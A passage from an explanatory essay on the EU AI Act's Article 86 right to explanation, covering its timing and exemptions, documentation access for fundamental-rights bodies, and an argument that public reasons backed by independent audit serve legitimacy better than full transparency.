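FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for Article 86. The right in Article 86 therefore already exists on paper. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right probably has little practical effect before then, though a court could disagree.

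The Act applies to systems put on the market before the new date only after a significant change in their design, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption refers to the whole regulation, so it could prevent requests under Article 86 as well as exempt systems from the logging rules. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws offer equal protection, and it can limit Articles 12 and 13 in those cases. Meanwhile, someone refused credit by an automated system can already use the GDPR.

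The 2026 changes improve access for public bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. They are entitled to receive it in accessible language and in a machine-readable format, so they can both read it and run their own analysis.

### Justification and legitimacy

Lawmakers who require explanations assume that people want to understand and contest decisions. A government also needs people to accept decisions that go against them. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argue that full transparency is the wrong way to gain that acceptance. They recommend telling the public the reasons for a decision and who is accountable for it, without exposing the whole process.

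In a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*, an official types in a claimant's details and announces, "Computer says no." The claimant deserves a reason, but the scene would only become more absurd if the official turned the screen round to show a huge collection of decision trees and said that this was the entire process.

Full transparency would also involve much more than the algorithm. A council that used AI to decide which buildings to renovate first would have to publish its debates about goals, the programmers' deliberations, the training and test data, the source code, and records of how officials used the results. Most residents would read none of it, but they might reasonably dispute the council's decision to put low costs ahead of the age of the buildings, which is a political choice that no record of the program's calculations can justify.

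Supporters of full disclosure reply that hiding nothing shows respect for people, even those who can't follow the details. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht doubt that full disclosure makes decisions seem more legitimate. They draw on earlier social science research, not a new experiment with AI, so their argument is plausible but not settled.

It also concerns *perceived* legitimacy, and people may accept a false justification because it sounds reasonable, much as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers. The Austrian customer discovered a problem with her flattering score only because the operator had already turned her down. If the operator had offered her the contract at a higher price, she might have believed the score and never complained. The argument for giving the public reasons is therefore much stronger when someone independent can check them against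 the record. The council could publish its reasons for renovating one school before another, and give its auditor the data, the code and the logs.
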